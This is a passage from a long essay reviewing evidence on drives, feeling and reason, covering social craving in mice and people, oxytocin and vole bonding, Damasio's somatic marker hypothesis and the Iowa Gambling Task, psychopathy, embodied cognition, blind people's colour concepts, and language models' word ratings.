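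Mice seem to sense company largely by touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider for three days, but not touch them, later sought contact as strongly as mice that had lived alone. Isolated mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after thirty trips through the cloth tunnel they sought less contact with other mice. The cloth is rather like saccharin, since it partly satisfies the drive for company without supplying any.

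The strength of the rebound varied greatly across the six mouse strains the team tested, and one of the two strains they studied most closely showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. In *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that a week alone increased the craving for company in adolescent male mice but not in adult males. In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (2025), another team reported that temporarily silencing nearby cells in female mice weakened the effects of isolation, but destroying them did not reduce social investigation. Other cells may take over after permanent damage.

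Laboratories also disagree about whether loneliness competes with hunger. In Dulac's laboratory, isolated mice lost weight, and stimulating one pathway from the isolation cells suppressed eating. In *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* (2025), isolated mice ate more than usual. There is good evidence that mice have something like an appetite for company, but researchers agree less about how it interacts with other appetites.

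### A day without people and a day without food

*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova et al., 2020) tested whether people crave company as they crave food. Forty healthy adults with active social lives each spent ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. On the isolation day they had no social media, email or fiction. After each session they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, for comparison, flowers.

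Thirty-six of the forty participants felt lonelier after the ten hours of isolation than before. On a scale from 0 to 100, craving for company averaged 66 after isolation, and craving for food averaged 80 after fasting. The difference is clearer when we account for how much the increases varied from person to person. The published statistics imply that craving for company rose by about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual increases, and craving for food by about 2.9.

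The scans gave weaker evidence of a similarity. The researchers examined the part of the midbrain where many cells release dopamine, a chemical closely involved in motivation, and defined the region in two ways. When they defined it by anatomy, the response to social pictures was not reliably greater after isolation than after fasting. When they defined it by which spots responded most to reward and novelty, the response to social pictures was greater after isolation, and the response to food pictures was greater after fasting. A program trained to tell food from flowers in the brain scans of fasting people could also tell social pictures from flowers after isolation, but with only 54 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. It was about as accurate on an ordinary day.

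Compared with an ordinary day, isolation lowered the midbrain's response to food but did not reliably raise its response to social pictures. This looks more like competition between needs than a simple rise in one of them.

Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, compared eight hours without social contact to eight hours without food in thirty women. On an ordinary day, the women had a meal and a half-hour call with friends or family every two hours. On the other days, they went without either the calls or the food. Going without calls raised their desire for contact by 14 points out of 100, and going without food raised their desire for food by 35. In standardised terms, the effects of fasting were almost twice as large. The women felt about equally tired in both cases, although they had eaten on the isolation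 day, and their stress hormones did not change.

The calls suggest a difference between women and mice, because contact without touch evidently helped the women, though only partly. Their desire for contact still rose by about 1.5 points an hour on the days with calls, compared with 3.7 on the days without.

The same researchers also followed 87 adults during a COVID-19 lockdown. On days without social interaction, people felt lonelier, as expected, but unexpectedly wanted contact less. Stijovic and colleagues point out that lonely people may come to see others as threatening. People may also have avoided company on days when they already wanted to be alone, since the researchers didn't assign the isolated days.

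On this evidence, people have a real desire for company that can grow within hours, though it is weaker and more variable than hunger. Both experiments used healthy volunteers who knew when they could leave, so we can learn little from them about lasting deprivation, such as that experienced by children raised in institutions.

### Morality as extended care

A social mammal can want company without caring about its companions. A lonely mouse might seek out her sister simply because being alone is unpleasant. The philosopher Patricia Churchland has tried to explain how concern for others arose and how morality could have grown from it.

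Her account begins with self-preservation. To survive, an animal needs circuits that make it respond to its own hunger, injury and danger. In mammals, whose young are born helpless, evolution modified these circuits so that a mother responds to threats to her offspring somewhat as she responds to threats to herself. In some species this care spread to mates, relatives and companions. Charles Darwin had already proposed that the moral sense first arose from parental and social instincts, as Narvaez (2014) recounts in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*.

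Churchland thinks morality requires more than care. People must also understand what others think and feel, solve the problems of living together, and learn the practices of their group. She thinks values come before rules. People first care about their children and about peace with their neighbours, then find arrangements that serve these concerns, and only later state some of those arrangements as principles. In her view, moral reasoning mostly involves balancing many considerations until a workable solution appears, and it does not need a final goal supplied by reason.

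This gives the origin claim a plausible history, but parental care favors a parent's own young, and a mother who protects hers may attack a stranger's. The student who gave up meat came to care about animals that were neither relatives nor companions, and Singer would say that reasoning led her to do so. Churchland can answer that the reasoning had to start from some care she already felt. Singer could accept this and still ask why care that evolved for offspring should extend to pigs, when nothing in its evolutionary history required it to.

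The biological details are easier to test. Churchland gives an important role to oxytocin, a hormone that acts in birth, nursing and social bonding. Much of the evidence came from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. Vitale and Smith (2022) report in *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* that separation from its mate makes a vole anxious only if the two had a strong bond. In earlier experiments, drugs that blocked oxytocin receptors prevented voles from forming these bonds.

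In 2023 a team led by Devanand Manoli and Nirao Shah reported on voles genetically altered to lack working oxytocin receptors. The researchers expected the animals not to bond, but males and females preferred their mates to strangers much as other voles do, and mothers gave birth and raised pups to weaning.

One explanation is that voles born without the receptor compensate for its absence as they develop, while a drug acts too suddenly for that. This would also fit the mouse experiments, in which Liu and colleagues weakened the rebound after isolation by briefly blocking oxytocin receptors. Another explanation is that the earlier drugs affected something besides the oxytocin receptor.

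Later work suggests that the oxytocin receptor still matters. In 2025 Annaliese Beery's group at Berkeley reported that female voles without it were slow to form friendships with other females. Ordinary voles came to prefer a familiar companion after about a day together, while the altered voles took up to a week. In a larger group, the altered voles also lost track of their companions sooner. Oxytocin seems to help voles bond quickly and selectively, though voles without its receptor can still bond with a mate.

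These results are compatible with Churchland's evolutionary claim, because care for others could have grown out of care for offspring whichever chemicals are involved. They do count against the simpler story that one hormone is the basis of attachment and therefore of morality. They also make her account harder to test, since disabling one part of the system that produces care may reveal little about what the whole system does.

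### How could an inborn signal concern a colleague?

Adults usually want things that involve ideas no gene could specify. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires may feel ashamed, but evolution cannot have given her a circuit for recognising scientists. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a solution, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes in an essay for Asterisk.

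Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, builds a person's knowledge of the world from experience. The *steering subsystem*, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains mostly fixed circuits for inborn reactions and reward signals. But the steering circuits cannot interpret what the learning subsystem has learned. A newly learned concept such as "colleague" is one pattern of activity among many, with no label to show that it refers to a person.

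Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, begins with a simpler case, the fear of spiders:

1. A fixed circuit in the brainstem detects a skittering shape and sets off a jittery feeling.
2. Other circuits, which Byrnes calls *thought assessors*, learn to predict this reaction from whatever the person is thinking at the time. Connections that help the prediction grow stronger, and the rest weaken.
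3. After enough experience, the idea of a spider is itself a good predictor.
4. The prediction can then set off the reaction without any help from the eyes. The person feels jittery when somebody tells her that there is a spider behind her.

Byrnes thinks something similar happens with people. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch produce a signal that another human is present, and an assessor learns to produce the same signal whenever we think of someone. To explain shame, he also needs the brain to register what the other person is feeling. He suggests that thinking of somebody briefly draws attention away from our own bodily state, and that the steering circuits then treat any feeling the cortex represents as the other person's. If that person is a friend and seems pleased, the result is a reward. If the friend seems pleased while thinking about us, the same circuit makes us want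 people to like and admire us. Looking foolish in front of an admired colleague would then be painful because the colleague seems displeased while thinking about us.

Parts of this are well supported. Experiments in Dulac's laboratory show that cells in the hypothalamus can drive a mouse to seek company. Marblestone also cites young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and practise until they can reproduce it. Some of their dopamine cells respond according to how closely each note matches the remembered song, so a reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned. But a remembered song is much simpler than the idea of a colleague, and nobody has traced a path in a human brain from that idea to a feeling of shame.

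Byrnes regards the division into two systems and the learned predictors as "rock-solid", feels fairly good about the step involving other people's feelings, and calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative. The evidence does not justify calling the two systems and the learned predictors rock-solid. Psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke argue that babies are born with some understanding of objects and other agents. If they are right, the cortex does not have to build all its concepts from nothing. Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated, and Byrnes still called it a sketch in a 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

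If the proposal is roughly right, it complicates the origin claim. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes separates inborn drives from desires. For him, a desire, such as world peace, is a learned idea that came to seem good as an end in itself because it was active just before a reward. People could therefore acquire final goals during their lives, including ones their ancestors could not have understood. Reasoning could help, because a new thought can be rewarding or painful. When an argument led the student to picture a pig as a creature that suffers, her sympathy may have responded to pigs for the first time. Williams similarly allowed that imagination can create new desires.

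### Curiosity

A person could want company, food and warmth without much intellect. Curiosity is harder to classify, because it is a drive for knowledge. Hume recognised this and ended his discussion of the passions in the *Treatise* with a chapter on curiosity, or the love of truth, in which he compared philosophy to hunting.

Monkeys also want information for its own sake. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka published experiments in which thirsty monkeys could choose to find out a few seconds early whether they were about to get a large or a small drink of water. The monkeys nearly always chose to find out, even though knowing did not change the size of the drink. Some of the dopamine cells that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information. In 2015, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin reported that monkeys would give up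 some water to learn the result of a gamble early.

These monkeys may still have been interested in water and only wanted to end the suspense. That explanation is harder to apply to the rhesus monkeys that Harry Harlow studied around 1950, which learned to take apart mechanical puzzles without being given food. Marblestone also lists play and exploration among the activities that evolution made rewarding in themselves, because they teach an animal skills it will need later.

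Curiosity does not fit neatly into Keramati and Gutkin's model. Its set level is hard to define, and learning about a subject often makes people want to know more, whereas a meal usually ends hunger. The model could account for this by treating each answer as satisfying one question and raising others, but it would then need a new quantity for every question and would no longer predict much.

Curiosity seems to be part of our biological inheritance, which partly supports the claim that human goals come from being a social mammal. But it counts against the stronger claim that reasoning always serves a social or bodily need. A woman who spends her evenings on a problem in number theory may want only the answer. Her motive may be inborn, but it is not social, because she could have it on a desert island. Pursuing the answer also takes considerable intellect.

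Curiosity is a final goal that people have before they reason, so it does not support the rationalist claim that reasoning alone can give people goals. It leads them to follow an argument to its end, but it is still disputed whether the conclusion can then give them another goal, such as sparing pigs.

### One drive, many aims

A more general objection to explaining human goals by drives is that nearly everyone has the same drives, but people pursue very different aims. The wish to be respected has led some men into monasteries and others into the army. In Owen Wingrave's family, it led men into the army for generations, until Owen refused. If the student had grown up among cattle farmers, her wish to be like the people she admired might have kept her eating beef.

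The same drive can lead to opposite actions in the same situation. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes an inborn tendency to feel bad when a friend seems to be suffering. A person can stop the bad feeling by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is exaggerating, or starting to think of him as an enemy. The drive therefore cannot explain why one person helps and another looks away. Byrnes thinks other motives make the difference, including the pleasure of imagining that people would admire one's compassion. But what people admire varies from one community to another.

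A defender of the drives can reply that they limit which aims will last. On Byrnes's account, a learned desire fades if it stops predicting any reward. This would explain why no society has made its members enjoy loneliness or feel indifferent to all children. Hermits are an obvious difficulty, though Byrnes could say that a hermit feels the approval of God or of an imagined audience, and this may be true of many hermits. But if he could say it of every hermit, no way of life could count against his theory, which is the same weakness that the Humean's hidden desires have.

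## Can people decide well when feeling is impaired?

Drives may give people goals, but the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people also need feeling to choose how to pursue them. His evidence came from patients with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who reportedly became reckless after an iron bar went through his skull in 1848, but Damasio's account of him is disputed. The patients whom Damasio's laboratory in Iowa could test are better evidence.

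### An accountant with a brain tumour

Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, describes a patient known as EVR. He was a successful accountant with a wife and two children when, at 35, surgery for a brain tumour removed this part of his brain on both sides. He then put all his money into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, despite his relatives' warnings, and went bankrupt. After that, employers fired him for being disorganised and late. His wife left him. He remarried a month after the divorce, again against advice, and that marriage ended in divorce two years later.

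EVR scored normally or better on tests of intelligence and memory. He understood complicated financial matters, and when researchers gave him social and moral problems, he answered as sensibly as healthy people. But he needed about two hours to get ready for work, and he could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing seating plans, menus and management. He refused to part with dead houseplants and six broken fans.

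Colombetti points out that this history includes two different problems. EVR could not make up his mind in the restaurant case, but he decided too quickly in the business case. A theory of what went wrong has to explain both.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio noticed that EVR and similar patients also had unusually weak emotional reactions, and he suspected that this was why they decided badly. His *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means bodily) says roughly the following, according to Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*:

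1. When something turns out well or badly, a person has a bodily reaction, and her brain learns to associate that reaction with the situation.
2. When she later considers a similar option, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps to bring the reaction back. This is the somatic marker. Her body may actually change, or her brain may only represent the change, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop.
3. The marker makes the option seem attractive or unattractive. She may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing.
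4. She gives her attention to the promising options and weighs the costs and benefits of those alone.

Without the second step, a person would have to weigh every option in full, which would explain why EVR took hours to choose a restaurant. To explain the bankruptcy, Damasio added that markers make people wary of options that are attractive now but harmful in the long term.

Colombetti separates two hypotheses about somatic markers because they predict different failures. Patients without markers should struggle to decide if people need markers to choose at all, but should choose readily and rashly if people need them only for foresight.

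### Four decks of cards

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others designed the *Iowa Gambling Task* to reproduce the patients' difficulties in a laboratory. A player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time, without knowing that the game will end after 100 cards. Each card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D. Some cards also carry a loss, and the losses in every ten cards from a deck total $1,250 in A and B but only $250 in C and D. Decks A and C spread that total over five of the ten cards, while B and D put it all on one card.

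The expected value of a card is what it pays on average. In decks B and D, nine cards in ten carry no loss, so:

- Deck B: 9/10 × $100 + 1/10 × ($100 − $1,250) = $90 − $115 = **−$25 a card**
- Deck D: 9/10 × $50 + 1/10 × ($50 − $250) = $45 − $20 = **+$25 a card**

Deck A has the same expected value as B, and C the same as D.

A new player cannot see this, because the bad decks start well. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the cards in order, and the first loss in deck B comes on the ninth card. After eight cards, a player has won $800 from B, compared with $400 from D. Deck A's losses begin on the third card, but a player who takes only from A does not have a net loss until the tenth.

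In the first experiment, 44 healthy people tried all the decks, leaned towards A and B at first, and came to prefer C and D between the 20th and 40th cards. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B and lost money. EVR played several times and never improved.

Bechara's team then measured the players' skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. Patients and healthy players both reacted after winning or losing. Only the healthy players also began to react before they took a card, and they reacted more strongly when they were about to take one from a bad deck.

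*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) describes an experiment in which researchers periodically stopped the game to ask players what they thought was going on. Healthy players seemed to choose well, and to sweat before risky choices, even before they could say which decks were bad. About 30 per cent of them never worked the game out but still played normally. Half of the patients worked it out but still chose badly.

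### What the players knew

The 1997 experimenters asked only open questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. When students chose well, they could nearly always say which decks were better and give a rough estimate that justified the choice. They knew the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Another 20 students answered the original questions and played about as well, so the first group probably had not learned the game from the detailed questions.

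Conscious knowledge could therefore explain both the good choices and the sweating. Maia and McClelland do not claim to have proved this, because people may know which deck is better and still choose it for some other reason. They also note that the 1997 evidence that people chose well before they had any conscious hunch was not statistically significant.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that their hypothesis is about emotion and that a marker can be conscious. The reply is fair, because Damasio had allowed for conscious markers since 1994, but it leaves the hypothesis harder to distinguish from other theories of how people choose. Dunn and colleagues regard it as a retreat, because the Iowa group had earlier emphasized unconscious signals.

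The Iowa group's better argument concerned patients who knew which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The group thought these patients lacked the feeling that normally turns knowledge into action, and that the students' lapses supported the same conclusion. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that someone who is still unsure about a deck has good reason to try it again. This convincingly explains the students' behaviour, but less convincingly that of a patient who has understood the game and keeps losing.

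### What sweating shows

The bad decks also involve larger sums, so players might sweat simply because more money is at stake. Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 by giving the larger wins and losses to the good decks. Players still preferred the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing from them. Damasio's group replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. That may be true, but skin conductance is a poor way to tell pleasant from unpleasant feelings, so the reply needs evidence from another bodily measure.

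*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined the results for healthy players. Across 15 studies with 1,147 people, the correlation between skin responses before a choice and success in the game was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The skin responses would account for about 5 per cent of the differences in how well people played. In eight studies that compared responses before bad and good decks, the effect was only 0.10. The two largest effects came from experiments with 12 people each, while the largest study, with 445 people, found an effect of 0.09. Studies that found no difference may also have gone unpublished.

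Later work has not clarified the matter. In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, losses produced stronger skin responses than gains in one experiment and weaker ones in the other.

A correlation cannot show whether bodily reactions guide choices or merely accompany them. A better test is how people play when the brain gets less information from the body. Dunn and colleagues describe six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating. These patients played better than healthy people, and patients with spinal cord injuries at the neck played as well as healthy people.

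Defenders of the hypothesis can say that these patients still had signals from the face or hormones, or relied on the as-if loop. Either could be right, but nobody could find a patient who had lost both the as-if loop and every bodily signal, so in this form the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute.

### Trouble with changing course

The patients may simply have had trouble with *reversal learning*, which means learning to give up a choice that used to pay. The game requires this because the bad decks start well. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played as well as healthy people. If the patients had lacked the markers that everyone needs to choose well, they should have had trouble with the cards in any order.

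Bechara and colleagues replied that a person needs a "stop" signal to abandon a choice, and that this signal is emotional. They added that the patients left a bad deck after a loss but went back to it sooner than other players. Maia and McClelland answered that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps select actions. Damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal learning, so the stop signal probably doesn't need to pass through the body.

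The game is also a poor test of foresight. A card from deck B loses $25 on average as soon as it is turned over, so a player who cared only about the next card would have the same reason to avoid B as one who planned ahead. Colombetti concludes that the task cannot show whether the patients ignored the future.

Dunn and colleagues list other explanations, including apathy and a taste for risk, and note that about one healthy adult in five also plays badly. They conclude that the task can no longer serve as major evidence for the hypothesis. This seems right, but reversal learning does not explain the gap between what patients know and what they do. In a 1994 experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in this region learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the rule changed, they could report the change but often kept following the old rule.

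### Moral judgement with less sympathy

Choosing cards requires little concern for other people. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, twelve with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The six patients had IQs from 84 to 143. All had weak skin responses to disturbing pictures, and interviews and relatives' reports indicated that they had lost much of their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

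The patients answered much as others did when a dilemma was not moral, or when the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. They differed only when they had to weigh a direct, upsetting harm, such as smothering a baby, against a greater benefit to others, such as saving a group of people. Their odds of approving such an act were nearly five times those of healthy people. The size of this difference is very uncertain because there were so few patients.

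Every patient also rejected acts such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, although healthy people found these acts just as upsetting as those in the harder dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they already knew, and that when a rule against harming people conflicted with one in favour of saving lives, the patients felt less of the aversion that would favour the rule against harm. This suggests that feeling affects the verdict in some hard cases, as it may in healthy people's moral intuitions. It does not show that the patients reasoned worse, since a utilitarian would say they gave the right answer.

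The patients also still had some emotion. In another experiment, patients with this kind of damage were unusually likely to turn down an unfair share of money, apparently out of anger, even though refusing left them with nothing.

Children who suffer such damage may be worse off. Dunn and colleagues report a 1999 study of two adults who had injured their prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, they made bad decisions despite intact general intelligence, but they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions, which he did not. EVR had learned the rules long before his operation, so feeling may matter more for acquiring moral knowledge than for using it later. However, the study covers only two people, and a child who has trouble changing their behavior after punishment might learn rules badly for that reason alone.

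### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths lack guilt and have little concern for others, and philosophers often cite them as people who know what is right but do not care. If that is accurate, moral knowledge does not motivate by itself, which is what the Humean theory predicts.

Researchers disagree about how well psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked offenders whether various acts would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them. Most people say that hitting someone would still be wrong but that talking in class would not. The psychopaths in his study tended to call both wrong, which suggested that they did not grasp the difference. But they may have answered this way to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a version of the test that made this strategy harder to use,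 and overall psychopathy scores did not predict performance.

Even a perfect score on a test of moral judgment would not settle whether a psychopath understands why cruelty is wrong. A person can learn which acts other people condemn without condemning them himself, as an atheist can learn which foods a religion forbids. A rationalist can argue that the psychopath has only this second-hand knowledge, and that someone who really saw why cruelty is wrong would be moved.

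It is also unclear whether psychopaths are incapable of concern. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, cite evidence that psychopathic offenders did not empathise spontaneously but did when researchers encouraged them to. If so, they show little concern partly because they seldom try to empathise.

Scheffer and colleagues expected something similar in 13 patients with ventromedial damage. For each of 40 photographs of child refugees, people chose whether to share the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The patients chose to share the feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people with other brain damage and 37 per cent for healthy people, so they showed no sign of avoiding empathy. But in an earlier experiment, healthy people gave a partner more money after overhearing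 the partner talk about a personal tragedy, while patients with this damage did not. These patients may be willing to empathise but less moved when they do, which is different from psychopathy, though the two conditions are often compared.

### Goals, speed or reasoning?

These patients are evidence against a strong form of the dependence claim, which was that reasoning itself fails without feeling. EVR could discuss a moral problem sensibly, and others worked out which decks were bad. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested whether such patients' choices were consistent. A person who prefers a first chocolate bar to a second, and the second to a third, should prefer the first to the third. The patients' choices varied more from one occasion to the next than other people's, but they fitted this rule.

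Feeling can also make decisions worse. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) found that healthy people's earlier bets biased their later ones, and that people with damage in or near the ventromedial prefrontal cortex showed less of this bias. In a 2005 investment game, patients with ventromedial damage did better than healthy players because earlier wins and losses affected them less.

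There is some evidence that feeling speeds up choice. EVR spent hours choosing restaurants, and Dunn and colleagues describe patients with damage in this part of the brain who performed normally on several decision tasks but took longer to choose. These delays fit Damasio's idea that feeling narrows the options, but they could have other causes.

The patients still had some goals. EVR wanted to run a business and to marry again, and the card players wanted the $100. But they may have held their goals less firmly. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* reports a study of 23 people with damage in various parts of the brain. Those with ventromedial damage were less inclined to stick with a goal after it would have been better to switch. This was an advantage in the experiment, but it might not be in ordinary life, where most projects go through bad weeks. The result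 concerns how people keep a goal they have already chosen, so it doesn't show whether feeling gave them the goal.

The narrow conclusion is that people with impaired feeling can still reason, but often have trouble turning what they know into prompt and steady choices. Even this may overstate the role of feeling. Dunn and colleagues mention a patient, RMB, who had damage in and around this region and did badly at the gambling task, although RMB's emotional reactions seemed largely normal. The region has several functions, so EVR may have lost other abilities besides feeling.

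## Does abstract thought depend on having a body?

Damasio's patients had lost some of their capacity for feeling, but they still had working bodies. Some defenders of the dependence claim think a mind without a body could not reason either. Researchers have defended at least three theses under the name *embodied cognition*. All of them hold that thinking depends on the body's senses, movements and needs, not just on its supply of blood and oxygen.

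- The **reuse thesis** is that people think with the same brain systems they use to see, touch, feel and move, even when they think about justice.
- The **influence thesis** is that the present state of someone's body, such as her posture or expression, affects what she feels and judges.
- The **enactive thesis** is that only a living thing, with its own survival at stake, has a point of view.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone could use the motor areas of her brain to think about justice while lying still. A warm bath could make a magistrate more lenient even if no part of her idea of leniency came from her senses.

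### From experience to ideas

On the classical view, a concept is a symbol, much like a word, with an arbitrary connection to what it stands for. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how such symbols could mean anything if they were connected only to one another. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

In *Grounded Cognition*, the psychologist Barsalou (2026) describes an answer he first proposed in 1999. When a girl meets a dog, the parts of her brain that handle sight, movement and emotion become active, and her memory stores a record of that activity. Her brain can later replay some of this activity when no dog is there, which Barsalou calls a *simulation*. Memories of many dogs combine, perhaps with help from the word "dog", into a concept she can use to think about dogs in general.

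It is less clear how this could work for ideas of things nobody can see or touch. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed that people understand abstract things through physical ones. We speak of a warm friend or of defending a position in an argument, and Lakoff and Johnson thought such phrases reveal how we think as well as how we talk.

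Lakoff and Rafael Núñez later applied the idea to arithmetic. A child who plays with blocks learns that putting two piles together makes a bigger pile, and that taking the same blocks away restores the original one. If she thinks of numbers as piles, she can apply these facts to addition and subtraction. No pile contains minus three blocks, so for negative numbers she needs another metaphor, such as steps along a path that continues behind the starting point. But to see that piles no longer work and a path would, she seems to need some grasp of number that neither metaphor gave her.

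A follower of Barsalou might explain the concept of justice by starting with whole situations. A boy sees his sister get the bigger slice of cake, feels angry, and watches his father cut the cake again. After many such episodes, he could recognise the same pattern of events and feelings in a court case. This is a plausible account of how children start to learn the concept, but it does not explain how an adult decides whether a tax is just when she cannot picture anyone who has been cheated. Barsalou finds it remarkable how little either side understands about abstract concepts, though he thinks the classical view has done worse.

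### Is the brain activity a by-product?

Brain scans provided some of the best-known evidence for the reuse thesis. In *4E Cognition*, Newen and Gallagher (2026) cite a 2004 experiment in which the word "kick" coincided with activity in brain areas that control the foot, "pick" with areas for the hand, and "lick" with areas for the mouth.

In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza replied that this activity might be a by-product. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but nobody thinks they recognised the bell by salivating. Activity could likewise spread to the motor areas after a person has understood "kick". Mahon and Caramazza also pointed to patients who can no longer use a hammer correctly but can still name one and say what it is for. In their view, abstract symbols form the core of a concept, and sensory and motor information enriches it.

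One way to test this reply is to disturb the motor areas and see whether understanding suffers. At a meeting described in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), the psychologist Daniel Casasanto argued that it does, citing magnetic stimulation experiments. But many effects of this kind are changes in speed, and a person who takes slightly longer to recognise the word "kick" still knows what it means.

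In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported that people judged a sentence such as "Art handed you the pen" faster when they answered by moving a hand towards themselves, and "You handed Art the pen" faster when they moved it away. In their first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or about 9 per cent of the average response time. This *action-sentence compatibility effect* became standard evidence that people simulate an action to understand a sentence about it.

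Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) repeated a later version of the experiment in 18 laboratories and reported the results in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Participants sat at a keyboard turned sideways, with one end close to the body, and held down a key in the middle while they listened to a sentence. Half of the 80 sentences were nonsense, such as "Art the pen handed you". If a sentence made sense, participants let go and pressed a key nearer to them or farther away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The researchers measured how soon participants let go, and had agreed in advance that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to support the theory.

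The analysis included 1,278 people, and no laboratory found a reliable effect. Native English speakers let go after an average of 1,935 milliseconds, whether or not the movement matched the sentence.

Both discoverers of the effect took part in this study, so hostility to the idea probably doesn't explain the result. Morey and colleagues warn against abandoning embodied theories over this result, since they tested one version of one task and other evidence comes from different methods. Their caution is reasonable, but those methods now need equally careful checks. Brain scans cannot replace the lost evidence, because Mahon and Caramazza's objection applies directly to them.

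### Colour without sight

If concepts consist largely of replayed experience, people who have never had the relevant experience should lack the concept or have a poorer one. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow but could not really understand colour.

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University tested this by asking blind and sighted adults to reason about colour. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Both groups also expected two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars, because a stop sign's colour has a purpose. The groups reasoned similarly about objects they had never heard of. Barratt explains that they could do this only by considering what kind of thing each object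 was.

The blind participants were less likely than the sighted ones to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana. This result is closer to the reverse of what Locke expected, which was that blind people would pick up isolated facts without understanding.

Other experiments found clearer differences between blind and sighted people. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who became blind early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour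 when sorting them into groups.

Blind people can therefore reason about colour without visual experience to replay, so people can grasp an idea without input from the sense associated with it. Barsalou could answthat blind people still have touch, hearing, hunger and a lifetime of moving around, and may build their idea of colour partly from these. Researchers would need to study a learner without a body to find out what language alone can teach.

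### What text can teach

A *language model* is a program trained to predict text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four language models with people, using about 4,400 words that thousands of volunteers had already rated. The volunteers had answered questions such as how exciting a word is, how easily they can picture what it names, and how much they experience that thing, such as a flower, by smelling it or through movements of the torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

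People disagree about how to rate words, so Xu and colleagues allowed for this when they compared each model with people on 18 kinds of rating. A model passed if it differed from a person no more than one person differed from another. The two text-only models passed 6 of 14 comparisons on ratings that did not ask directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, and none of the 22 on ratings that did. GPT-4 passed all seven comparisons of the first kind, four of the six about the senses and two of the five about movement.

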